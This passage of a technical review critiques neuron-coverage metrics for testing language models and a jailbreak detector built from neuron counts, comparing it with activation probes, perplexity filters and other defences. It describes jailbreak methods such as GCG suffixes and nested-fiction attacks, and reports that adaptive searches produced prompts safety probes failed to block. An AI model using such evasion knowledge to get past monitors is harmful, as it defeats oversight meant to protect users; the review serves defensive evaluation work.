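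That doesn't explain the NC results on the three larger models, where attention layers show the larger difference even in absolute terms. But NC uses one threshold for both layer types, and MLP neurons cross it more easily. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary prompts cover 51% of the attention-layer neurons and 77% of the MLP neurons. A fairer test would give each layer type its own threshold, chosen so that ordinary prompts cover the same share of both. Without that test, the results support measuring NC in attention layers at these thresholds, but not the broader claim that attention layers are more sensitive to attacks.

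### Which blocks

Zhou and colleagues also calculated RCG for each block. With NC, RCG was high across a continuous range of blocks in every model: blocks 1 to 8 of 12 in OPT-125M, 5 to 21 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 23 to 33 of 36 in Pythia-12B, and 5 to 30 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B-it, counting from block 0. Zhou and colleagues call these intermediate layers, but Pythia's range begins about two-thirds of the way through the model, roughly where the other three ranges end.

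Using one threshold for all blocks might by itself produce such ranges. Zhou and colleagues plotted the highest value that each neuron reached on the same data in each block of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that both the mean and the spread of these values grow with depth. One threshold is therefore likely to be too high for the early blocks, where few neurons reach it on any prompt, and too low for the late ones, where ordinary prompts push most neurons over it. NC could then separate the groups only in the middle blocks.

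TKNC compares neurons only with others in the same layer, so the growth in scale doesn't affect it. Its RCG varies much less from block to block and is generally a little higher in the first blocks than in the last. This would be expected if attack prompts looked different throughout the model and the threshold determined where NC could detect the difference. Setting a separate threshold for each block would test this.

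### Changing the comparison

RCG compares attack prompts only with paraphrases, so it still has the problem that attack prompts also differ from everyday prompts in their templates. The published figures are enough to calculate a stricter version that uses plain harmful prompts in place of paraphrases. For NC in the attention layers, this version equals the gaps of 4.3 to 16.5 points already seen between attack and plain harmful prompts. For NC in the MLP layers, RCG falls to 1.8%, 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%, in the order of the table. For TKNC, the stricter RCG is 4.4%, 4.8%, 6.8% and 8.3% in the attention layers and 1.6%, 9.4%, 3.2% and 2.4% in the MLP layers.

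The ranking of the layer types still holds, including the Llama-2 exception, although repeated prompts among the plain harmful ones inflate all these figures. The template problem also remains, since only the attack prompts have templates. Wang and colleagues found that their classifiers had learned two superficial cues, the format and phrasing of instructions and the presence of trigger words. Likewise, a block could have a high RCG because it responds strongly to formatting.

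The increase in TKNC also depends on the base suite. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with harmful requests asked directly, from the SorryBench benchmark, and added either everyday prompts or successful jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the everyday prompts raised TKNC by 33.78% and the jailbreaks by 9.09%. RCG would be zero if everyday prompts replaced the paraphrases. TKNC rises when the added prompts differ from those already in the suite, as the attacks did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

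### Other evidence about layers

The best layer for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones also depends on which harmless prompts a study uses. Balani and Panda (*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, 2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a layer's activations) on the last prompt token of two chat models. When the harmless prompts were everyday Alpaca instructions, the best layer was 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, the best layer was 23 in Qwen and 20 in Aya.

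Prompt length alone helped separate the prompts in the Alpaca comparison but was almost useless on XSTest. So the early layers may be enough when surface cues separate the prompts, while the distinction between similar-looking requests emerges later. The exact layer numbers are less reliable because the English scores were nearly perfect in both comparisons, and many layers may have come close to the best one.

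Two more studies found a clearer harm signal in later layers. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports probe accuracy rising from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones on a benchmark of harmful prompts that includes attacks. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how far prompts lie along a direction in activation space associated with harm. The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless ones stayed near zero.

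The results differ when jailbreaks are compared with plain harmful requests. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 32,507 everyday, harmful and jailbreak prompts, using seven attack methods for the jailbreaks, and projected their last-token activations in Vicuna-7B into a few dimensions. The jailbreak activations shifted away from those of plain harmful prompts from the earliest layers onward, and most in the early and middle layers. These layers roughly match the NC ranges for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-27B-it, but not the one for Pythia-12B.

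Gao and colleagues blame small samples, typically about 100 prompts, for earlier disputes over whether early, middle or deep layers matter most. Sample size probably contributed, but larger samples won't reconcile studies that compare different kinds of prompt. The wrapping could explain the early shift in their data as well as the coverage gap.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, found that MLP layers matter more than attention layers, which looks like the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' result. They tested six Qwen and Llama models on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in a few key words. As a model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced one component's output with its output on the harmless prompt, then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved toward those of the harmless run. Late MLP layers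 had the largest effect, and most attention layers had almost none.

The two results are compatible because coverage shows which parts of a model react differently, and a part can react differently without changing the next token. Ganguli and Moraffah's harmful prompts were also plain requests, which chat models usually refuse. In those models, the late MLP layers may determine whether the model refuses or answers, which isn't the same as causing harmful output.

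### The last prompt token and the answer

Zhou and colleagues next checked whether coverage distinguishes the groups better once the model starts to answer. They had each model generate ten tokens, always taking the most probable one, and recalculated RCG after each token. In the three larger models, RCG was highest at the last prompt token and fell considerably as the answer grew, in both layer types and with both NC and TKNC. In OPT-125M, it fluctuated in the attention layers and drifted downward in the MLP layers.

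They suggest that larger models produce more varied outputs, which narrows the differences between suites. The differences could also narrow if coverage at each step includes the earlier tokens, because ordinary prompts would then cover more neurons with every token and leave less room for a gap. They don't specify whether they counted coverage this way.

The gap appears before the model has written a word, so it can't be a reaction to harmful text in the answer. It reflects how the model has processed the prompt. The activations at the last prompt token might still contain information about whether the model will comply, because the model uses them to choose its first word. But if compliance were the main source of the gap, the gap would probably last as compliant answers and refusals diverge, and instead it shrinks.

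Ten tokens is a short window, however. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the model's opening, "Sure, here's a convincing death threat for you", takes up about ten tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to coverage while a model is writing the harmful part.

### Why the scores of different studies don't compare

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *LeCov* that a criterion for language models should reflect that they produce output over time. In their version of NC, a neuron counts as covered if it crosses the threshold at any step of generating the answer. A stricter version requires it to cross the threshold at more than a set number of steps. Ren and colleagues average over input tokens, arguing that this reduces noise and gives a stable summary of the whole text.

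| Study | Tokens | Values counted | NC on Llama-2 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | last prompt token | outputs of attention and MLP layers, scored separately | 0.51 attention, 0.77 MLP |
| Xie and colleagues | every step of the answer | MLP neurons | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Ren and colleagues | average over input tokens | outputs and intermediate values of both layer types | 0.97 on classification, 0.89 on text generation |

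Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 on four tokens. Its last value is 0.1, its average is 0.3 and its highest value, which the any-step rule uses, is 0.9. At a threshold of 0.25, the neuron is covered under the average and the any-step rule, but not at the last token. At 0.5, only the any-step rule covers it. That rule also favors long answers, because every additional token gives a neuron another chance to cross the threshold. Averaging can dilute a short attack suffix at the end of a long prompt, where a last-token measurement would be most sensitive to it.

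The studies also used different test inputs. Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 everyday prompts, Xie and colleagues used 1,000 prompts mutated from a question-answering benchmark, and Ren and colleagues used 5,000 inputs that their fine-tuned models had classified correctly. So scores of 0.97 in one study and 0.51 in another, both at a threshold of 0.25, do not show which suite tested its model more thoroughly.

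Wei and colleagues report an even higher NC for Llama-2-7B-Chat at the same threshold, 0.99 to 1.00 on direct harmful requests. Their scores appear to come from the running vector after blocks 15 to 18, which tends to hold larger numbers because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers. Growth in coverage can't be compared between these setups either, because from a base of 0.99, no set of prompts can raise coverage by more than about 1%.

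### Storage

The choice of tokens and criterion also determines how much storage is needed. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the states for 8,000 prompts, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. They estimate that those prompts make up 0.0002% of the training data, so storing the states for all of it would take about 2.6 exabytes.

Measuring only at the last prompt token takes far less storage than measuring at every token. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attention and MLP outputs at one token take up about one megabyte at four bytes per number, or roughly 8 gigabytes for 8,000 prompts.

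Some criteria don't require storing activations. With NC, a tester can discard each prompt's activations as soon as the program has noted which neurons crossed the threshold. Ren and colleagues show in their analysis of memory use that NC needs only a yes or no for each neuron, which for Llama-2-7B-Chat fits in 32 kilobytes regardless of the number of prompts. NLC has to keep a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, which takes about 4 gigabytes for the same model, or half that if each pair is stored once.

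## A jailbreak detector built from counts of active neurons

Zhou and colleagues first used these results to build a jailbreak detector. It counts how many attention-layer neurons a single prompt activates in each block, and a separate neural network uses those counts to classify the prompt as an attack or not.

### From prompt to verdict

The detector runs the prompt through the language model, records the output of every block's attention layer, and counts the neurons in each block whose output exceeds the NC threshold $T$. If $A_i$ is the set of attention-layer neurons in block $i$, the count for prompt $x$ is

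$$c_i(x) = |\{n \in A_i : \varphi(x,n) > T\}|$$

The detector presumably uses the same thresholds and token as the coverage experiments. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it would then count how many of a layer's 4,096 outputs exceed 0.25 at the last prompt token. With one count per block, there are 12 counts for OPT-125M, 32 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 for Pythia-12B. Zhou and colleagues did not test the detector on Gemma-2-27B-it.

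On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the counting step turns 131,072 activations into 32 whole numbers. It discards which neurons were active and how strongly.

The network that takes the counts as input has four hidden layers of 256, 2,048, 512 and 128 units. It has about 1.6 million weights and was trained on only 5,000 prompts, so it could probably memorize every prompt. Its accuracy on prompts from unfamiliar sources therefore matters more than its accuracy on prompts like its training data.

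Half of the training prompts came from Alpaca-GPT4 and half from JailBreakV. Zhou and colleagues first removed every GCG prompt from JailBreakV so that GCG could serve as an unfamiliar attack. Prompts were labeled by their source dataset, not by whether the attack worked, so the network learns to recognize attempts, which is good enough for detection. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the detector's output as showing whether a prompt triggers a jailbreak response.

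The test prompts include 500 new ones from each of the two training sources and four sets from other sources:

- TruthfulQA has 817 harmless questions, many of which invite a popular misconception.
- The GCG set has 200 harmful requests with GCG suffixes.
- DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, supplied 50 prompts.
- Masterkey, a system that writes jailbreaks automatically, supplied 200.

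| Test set | Prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 (harmless) | 500 | 97.00% | 95.60% | 94.60% |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | 817 | 95.47% | 91.43% | 82.13% |
| JailBreakV (attack) | 500 | 91.40% | 97.00% | 99.40% |
| GCG (attack) | 200 | 88.50% | 86.00% | 77.00% |
| DeepInception (attack) | 50 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Masterkey (attack) | 200 | 99.00% | 93.50% | 97.00% |
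| Average of the six | | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |

The mean over the three models is 93.61%, a good result for so little information. On OPT-125M, 12 counts were enough to classify prompts from four unfamiliar sources with 88.5% to 100% accuracy.

The average gives every test set equal weight, so one mistake on DeepInception counts as much as 16 on TruthfulQA. Four of the six sets consist of attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 66.67%.

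### Where the other detectors fail

Zhou and colleagues compared their detector with four other methods, two of them in two versions.

| Method | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |
| Perplexity filter, whole text | 45.73% | 47.86% | 47.56% |
| Perplexity filter, windows | 34.18% | 47.54% | 44.85% |
| PARDEN, whole text | 45.38% | 67.23% | 38.38% |
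| PARDEN, windows | 42.89% | 67.60% | 37.78% |
| Self-Reminder (attack sets only) | 11.25% | 73.63% | 10.63% |
| Clustering | 57.73% | 76.80% | 44.99% |

On OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, every one of these methods scored lower than flagging everything would. Their averages are low for different reasons.

A perplexity filter measures how unexpected a text is to a language model and blocks text above a cutoff. Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so the filter lets readable text through. It misclassified at most 2.8% of harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it caught 81.5% of GCG prompts because their suffixes are gibberish. It caught no DeepInception or Masterkey prompts on any model, and at best about 10% of JailBreakV prompts.

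PARDEN has the model repeat its own answer and treats a failure to do so as a sign that the answer was harmful. This only works if the model has learned to refuse harmful text. On the two models without safety training, PARDEN caught between 0% and 46% of each attack set. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the whole-text version caught 86.5% of GCG prompts and all the DeepInception prompts, but it also flagged 43% of the Alpaca prompts and 61% of the TruthfulQA questions.

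Self-Reminder adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Because it is a defense rather than a detector, it has no score on harmless prompts, and its average covers only the four attack sets. It worked reasonably well on Llama-2-7B-Chat but did almost nothing for the other two models, which had no safety training for the instruction to build on.

The clustering baseline computes cluster centers from the same 5,000 training prompts and assigns each new prompt to the nearest one. It had the highest average of the baselines on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only because it labeled nearly everything unfamiliar as an attack. It caught all the GCG, DeepInception and Masterkey prompts but also labeled all 817 TruthfulQA questions as attacks. On Pythia-12B, it correctly classified 99% of the TruthfulQA questions but missed every GCG prompt.

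Clustering is the only baseline that learned from the same training data, and it is a crude method. A classifier trained only on the text of the same 5,000 prompts would be a more informative baseline. Wang and colleagues tested a text-only classifier on harmful and everyday requests, using naive Bayes on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy exceeded 95% in most cases, close to that of classifiers trained on hidden states.

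In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied detectors for instructions that attackers hide in the web pages or files an AI agent reads. They found that text lengths and the position in the conversation were enough, without any model, to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since jailbreak templates are long, prompt length alone might also separate Zhou and colleagues' two training sets well, but they don't report testing this.

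### Errors that the averages hide

The TruthfulQA errors are the most worrying, because the questions are short, harmless and look nothing like jailbreaks. The detector flagged 37 of the 817 questions on OPT-125M, 70 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 146 on Pythia-12B. On each model, the false alarm rate was higher on TruthfulQA than on Alpaca. On Pythia-12B, it was 5.4% on Alpaca and 17.9% on TruthfulQA, even though the detector's average accuracy was 91.69%. All the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, so training did little to teach the network to recognize other harmless text.

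False alarms could be even more common on other kinds of harmless text. Neither harmless test set focuses on long documents, role-play or prompts with elaborate formatting, so the results don't show whether the detector would flag a novelist's request that the model stay in character.

The detector was weakest on GCG, missing 23, 28 and 46 of the 200 prompts on each model, in the order of the table. These prompts lack the role-play and rules common in the attacks it was trained on. On Pythia-12B, the perplexity filter caught 80% of them and the detector 77%, and the filter flagged only 1.2% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 17.9% for the detector. The two methods fail on different prompts, so combining them would make sense, but Zhou and colleagues report no results for a combination.

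The perfect DeepInception score is limited evidence because it comes from only 50 prompts. A detector with a true miss rate of up to about 6% could plausibly catch them all. The prompts are probably also very similar, since the method uses a fixed kind of story.

### How many flags are real attacks

The accuracy figures come from test sets with roughly as many attacks as harmless prompts, or within a factor of two. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary use. Let $p$ be the share of incoming prompts that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is then

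$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the detector caught 97% of the JailBreakV attacks and flagged 4.4% of the harmless Alpaca prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, then at these rates the detector would catch 97 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts and also flag about 4,396 harmless prompts. About 2% of the flagged prompts would be real attacks.

The share of flags that are real depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the catch rate, since catching every attack would add only three real attacks to the 4,493 flags. If harmless traffic resembled TruthfulQA, where the false alarm rate was 8.6%, only about 1% of flags would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A test with 500 Alpaca prompts couldn't confirm a rate that low, because it would produce only half a false alarm on average. The share of real flags is higher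 where attacks are more common, reaching about 18% if one prompt in 100 is an attack.

So this detector would be better used to screen prompts for a slower, more accurate check than to refuse every prompt it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system tested by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A probe (a simple classifier on activations) monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, but the whole system flagged only 0.05%. By that standard, a false alarm rate of 4.4% would be acceptable for a first stage.

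### Why this isn't coverage

The detector uses NC's threshold to count the active neurons in each layer. Dividing a layer's count by the layer's size gives its NC for a suite of one prompt. But the detector has no base suite, so the counts are an activation profile of that prompt.

A prompt's count of active neurons can lead to a different verdict than the coverage it adds. In the four-neuron example with $T = 0.5$, prompts A and B each activate n1 and n4. A new prompt that activated n2 and n3 would raise the coverage of {A, B} from 50% to 100%, but its count would be 2, the same as for A and B. A detector that used only this layer's count could not tell the new prompt from the other two. Conversely, a prompt can add no coverage but have an unusual count.

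The detector's accuracy is therefore evidence that activations carry information about the kind of prompt, not that gains in coverage identify attacks. Researchers had already seen that activations carry this kind of information in image classifiers. *NCCR* (2025) reports that images with the same label activate similar neurons and images with different labels activate different ones. It concludes that an input's neuron coverage depends on its class, and that trying to raise coverage blindly is unreasonable.

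The names were already being mixed up before language model testing. To detect adversarial inputs, *DLA* (2019) collects the activation values of all of a network's dense layers into one sequence per input and labels the sequence benign or adversarial. It calls the collection step neuron coverage extraction, although that step involves no set of tests and no threshold.

### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

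If activations carry the information, a probe can use them without the counting step. The most common kind is linear. It takes the vector $h$ that the model has computed for a token, often the last one in the prompt, and calculates

$$P(\text{attack}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, this takes 4,097 learned numbers, about one four-hundredth as many as the network that reads Zhou and colleagues' counts.

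Probes are almost perfect on prompts from the datasets they were trained on and much less reliable on others. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the omitted one. The drop was between 8 and 16.5 points on all four models tested.

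Fomin also trained a classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. This matters for Zhou and colleagues' detector because its harmless training prompts all came from one dataset and its attacks all came from another, so anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none of them closed the gap. One of them, removing the directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, made the average accuracy slightly worse, which suggests that the information about datasets and the information about attacks overlap.

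At its default threshold, the probe detected on average 71.2% of jailbreaks from unfamiliar datasets and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. A stricter threshold reduced these rates to 59.5% and 3.7%. Detection again varied widely between datasets. The probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues' detector caught 86% to 100% of unfamiliar attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which looks better than this, but the two tests differ too much to compare. Fomin's datasets include emails and the output of software tools, and the probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, which are ordinary office correspondence. Zhou and colleagues' detector has never been tested on such varied text.

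Changing the prompt can improve a probe somewhat. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, read the probe at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer. On datasets left out of training, this raised the AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to sort the message into class A or class B, without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious, so the improvement came mostly from asking for a classification at all.

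### False alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Zhou and colleagues' detector has not been tested on such requests. Its counts may be less sensitive to individual words, since they don't record which neurons were active, but they could easily vary with a prompt's length or format.

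Better training data reduces false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted to look like hidden instructions. Adding such texts to the training data, along with attacked conversations with the attack removed, cut the rate to between 3% and 16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These results cover applications that the probes saw in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied with the model and how the threshold was set.

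The same remedy might work for neuron counts. The detector could be trained on harmless requests in jailbreak templates, which the coverage experiment lacks. With templates in both classes, the network couldn't classify a prompt by its template alone.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' test sets existed before the detector did, but a real attacker can adapt to a detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested probes against an automated search for jailbreaks that the probe would let through. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests and separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.933. The same probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search produced.

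The same probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the attack had worked on only one of those 48 against the model with no defenses. In these 48 cases, the search ran out of attempts without finding a prompt that got past the probe.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a threshold set on one kind of harmless text doesn't carry over to another. When they set the probe to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. A probe on an early layer was better at telling two harmless collections apart (AUROC 0.866) than at telling harmful from harmless requests (0.643).

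Google has run into the same limits with the probes it uses in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them. Sending only the uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to a language model gave fewer misses than sending it every case. But their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

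There is no obvious reason why neuron counts would be harder to evade than probes. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the counts as easily as a probe's score, and the search that defeated the probes only had to check whether a prompt got past them.

### Whether counts add anything to a probe

The counts are calculated from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They could still help a linear probe on one layer, which has no access to other blocks and can't count how many neurons exceed a threshold. Using every block does seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe using all of a model's layers missed fewer attacks than probes using fewer layers, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that both hidden states and attention outputs separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, even in early layers.

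A single number per layer can also help separate harmful from harmless prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) does this on three models without training a classifier, by tracking how entropy, a measure of uncertainty, changes from layer to layer. For harmful prompts, the trend is downward in the Llama and Qwen3 models and upward in Gemma. If neuron counts vary between models in a similar way, a tester would need to train a new classifier for each model, as Zhou and colleagues did.

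But Zhou and colleagues did not compare their detector with a probe, and there seems to be no published comparison elsewhere. There is no evidence yet that neuron counts improve on probes, which have been through much harder tests. The counts don't save computation either, since both methods reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

The comparison would take little compute. A tester could train a linear probe on the same attention outputs for the same 5,000 prompts, score it on the same six test sets, and then add the counts as extra inputs to see whether the errors on TruthfulQA and GCG fall. The counts alone might do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with 32 inputs has less room to memorize the quirks of a dataset than one with 4,096. A third classifier given only the prompt's length would show how much of either result depends on the language model.

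## Ranking test prompts by coverage

A tester often has thousands of prompts and time to check the answers to only some of them. Zhou and colleagues propose starting with the prompts that add a lot of coverage and dropping those that add little. They tested this by sorting prompts into two groups. Xie and colleagues ranked prompts from four benchmarks using nine criteria of their own, but never defined the score they used to judge the rankings.

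### A threshold for redundant prompts

Zhou and colleagues start from the base suite $S$ of 1,500 ordinary prompts and measure how much coverage each further prompt adds. Their threshold $\tau$ is the average gain from a single paraphrase, where $P$ is the set of paraphrases:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[C(S \cup \{p\}) - C(S)\right]$$

A prompt counts as redundant if it adds less than $\tau$ to coverage and as high priority if it adds more. The criterion $C$ is presumably NC in the attention layers at the last prompt token, since the researchers say they built their applications on those findings. They tested the rule on 500 paraphrases, which should be labeled redundant, and 500 JailBreakV attack prompts, which should be labeled high priority.

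| Correct labels | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 91.60% | 83.40% | 72.60% |
| Attack prompts | 77.60% | 97.80% | 94.60% |
| Average | 84.60% | 90.60% | 83.60% |

Guessing would give 50%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rule would cut the pool from 1,000 prompts to 572, of which 489 are attacks.

Zhou and colleagues almost certainly tested the threshold on the same paraphrases they used to set it. They describe making only one set of 500 and mention no held-out set. This probably inflates the results only slightly, because they fit only one number and don't use the attack prompts to fit it.

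However, it does change what the paraphrase row means. If the threshold is the average of these 500 gains, the accuracy on paraphrases is the share of gains below that average. Suppose nine paraphrases add no neurons and a tenth adds ten. The average is one, nine of the ten fall below it, and the rule scores 90%. If the gains were spread evenly around the average, the rule would score about 50%. So the 91.60% on OPT-125M mainly shows that a few paraphrases account for much of the gain.

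### What the rule leaves unranked

The experiment separates everyday questions from jailbreaks, which a tester can usually already tell apart. Zhou and colleagues also checked by hand that the paraphrases produced similar answers to the original prompts, so the redundant half of the pool contains prompts already known to produce little new behavior.

More realistic pools would include prompts that are neither paraphrases nor attacks, and the rule is likely to work poorly on new everyday prompts. In the suites of equal size, 500 ordinary prompts added about as much NC as 500 plain harmful ones, which added about twice as much as paraphrases. The average new question about cooking or grammar would therefore probably exceed the threshold, although gains vary so much that many individual questions could still fall below it.

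The rule also can't separate successful attacks from failed ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it labels all but 11 of the 500 attack prompts high priority. JailBreakV's success rate on that model suggests that about 97 of the 500 fail, so at least 86 of the high-priority prompts would be failed attacks. Ranking by the size of the gain might still put the successful attacks nearer the top of that group, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the order or check which attacks succeeded.

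The OPT-125M result also suggests that many attack prompts cover the same new neurons. In the coverage experiment, 500 attack prompts together added only about 270 of the model's 9,216 attention neurons (768 in each of 12 blocks) to those the base suite had covered. Yet the rule labels 388 of the 500 attacks high priority, and each of those must add at least one new neuron. If both results come from the same 500 prompts, many of the 388 must add the same neurons.

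The ranking rule compares every prompt with the same fixed base suite, so two near-copies of a jailbreak get nearly the same gain and end up next to each other at the top. Recalculating the gains after each choice would fix this, since the second copy would then add almost nothing. It would also make the ranking depend more on variety, which helps only if the tester wants different failures and not just as many as possible.

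### Nine criteria for generated answers

Xie and colleagues designed LeCov, a set of nine criteria that each cover every step as a model generates its answer.

Four of them concern attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head outputs a vector at each step, not a single number that can be compared with a threshold, so Xie and colleagues summarize the vector by its mean, variance, kurtosis (how much of the spread comes from extreme values) or skewness (how lopsided the values are). The choice matters because the vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) have the same mean, 2, but variances of 0 and 12.

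They then divide the possible range of the summary into $k$ sections and count how many the test prompts reach. If $m_a(x,t)$ is the summary for head $a$ at step $t$ of the answer to prompt $x$, and $I^a_1$ to $I^a_k$ are the sections of that head's range, coverage over the set of heads $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{k\,|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left|\{i : m_a(x,t) \in I^a_i \text{ for some } x \text{ and } t\}\right|$$

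The four versions are KMAC (mean), KVAC (variance), KKAC (kurtosis) and KSAC (skewness). They work like KMNC but use one range per head instead of one per neuron.

It is not entirely clear what Xie and colleagues count as a head. They say a head in LLaMA-7B outputs 4,096 numbers, but that is the output size of the whole attention layer, and each of the layer's 32 heads produces 128.

Three criteria count MLP neurons. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) is the any-step version of NC, and frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) requires the neuron's output $\phi_n^t(x)$ to exceed the threshold $h$ at more than $r$ steps $t$ of the same answer:

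$$FHNC = \frac{\left|\{n : \exists x,\ |\{t : \phi_n^t(x) > h\}| > r\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) is the any-step version of TKNC.

The last two criteria use the model's output probabilities instead of its neurons. Entropy is high when the next-token probabilities are spread over many tokens, meaning the model is uncertain. The entropy criterion (KMEC) divides the range of entropy values into $k$ sections and gives the share that the answers reach. The likelihood criterion (KMLC) does the same with the average likelihood of the output at each step.

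Xie and colleagues rank prompts from highest to lowest coverage, apparently using each prompt's own coverage rather than its gain over a base suite. If so, all nine criteria share the any-step rule's bias toward long answers. For example, a 20-token answer can reach at most 20 sections of the likelihood range.

The ranking also saves no computing time on the model, because the model has to finish its answer before the criteria can be calculated. A tester saves only the work of judging answers, which can be more expensive than running the model when people do it. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues' rule only requires the model to read the prompt.

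### More topics, more coverage

Before ranking prompts, Xie and colleagues checked whether coverage reflects the variety of a test suite. They mutated 100 questions from TruthfulQA into 1,000 test prompts, varying how many of the dataset's categories the original questions came from. These are some of the results for LLaMA2-7B.

| Categories | KSAC | IHNC | ITNC | KMLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.908 | 0.188 | 0.325 |
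| 2 | 0.096 | 0.924 | 0.202 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.956 | 0.217 | 0.355 |
| All | 0.191 | 0.996 | 0.321 | 0.570 |

Coverage rose at every step in 25 of the 27 combinations of criterion and model. The exceptions were a dip in KVAC on LLaMA2-13B and a tie in IHNC on Vicuna. Every suite has 1,000 prompts, so suite size doesn't explain the rise. The large jump in the last row is probably because TruthfulQA has 38 categories and the first three rows use at most three of them.

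The nine criteria are not equally useful for telling a narrow test suite from a broad one. IHNC is already at 0.91 with one category, so it has little room to rise, while KSAC doubles between one category and all of them. Ren and colleagues also found that coverage rises with variety, in 30 of 33 configurations when they varied the number of categories in a suite.

That makes coverage a reasonable measure of a suite's breadth, but it is weaker evidence that coverage finds failures, because a broad suite can consist entirely of questions the model answers well. Ren and colleagues found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmlessly altered ones.

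### An error score with no definition

For the ranking experiment, Xie and colleagues selected the top 5%, 10% and 15% of prompts in four datasets. TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions, and an answer counts as a failure if GPT-judge, a model trained to assess answers, rates it untruthful. RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of texts that may lead a model to write something toxic, and Llama Guard judged the continuations. The results table covers LLaMA2-7B and Vicuna but not LLaMA2-13B.

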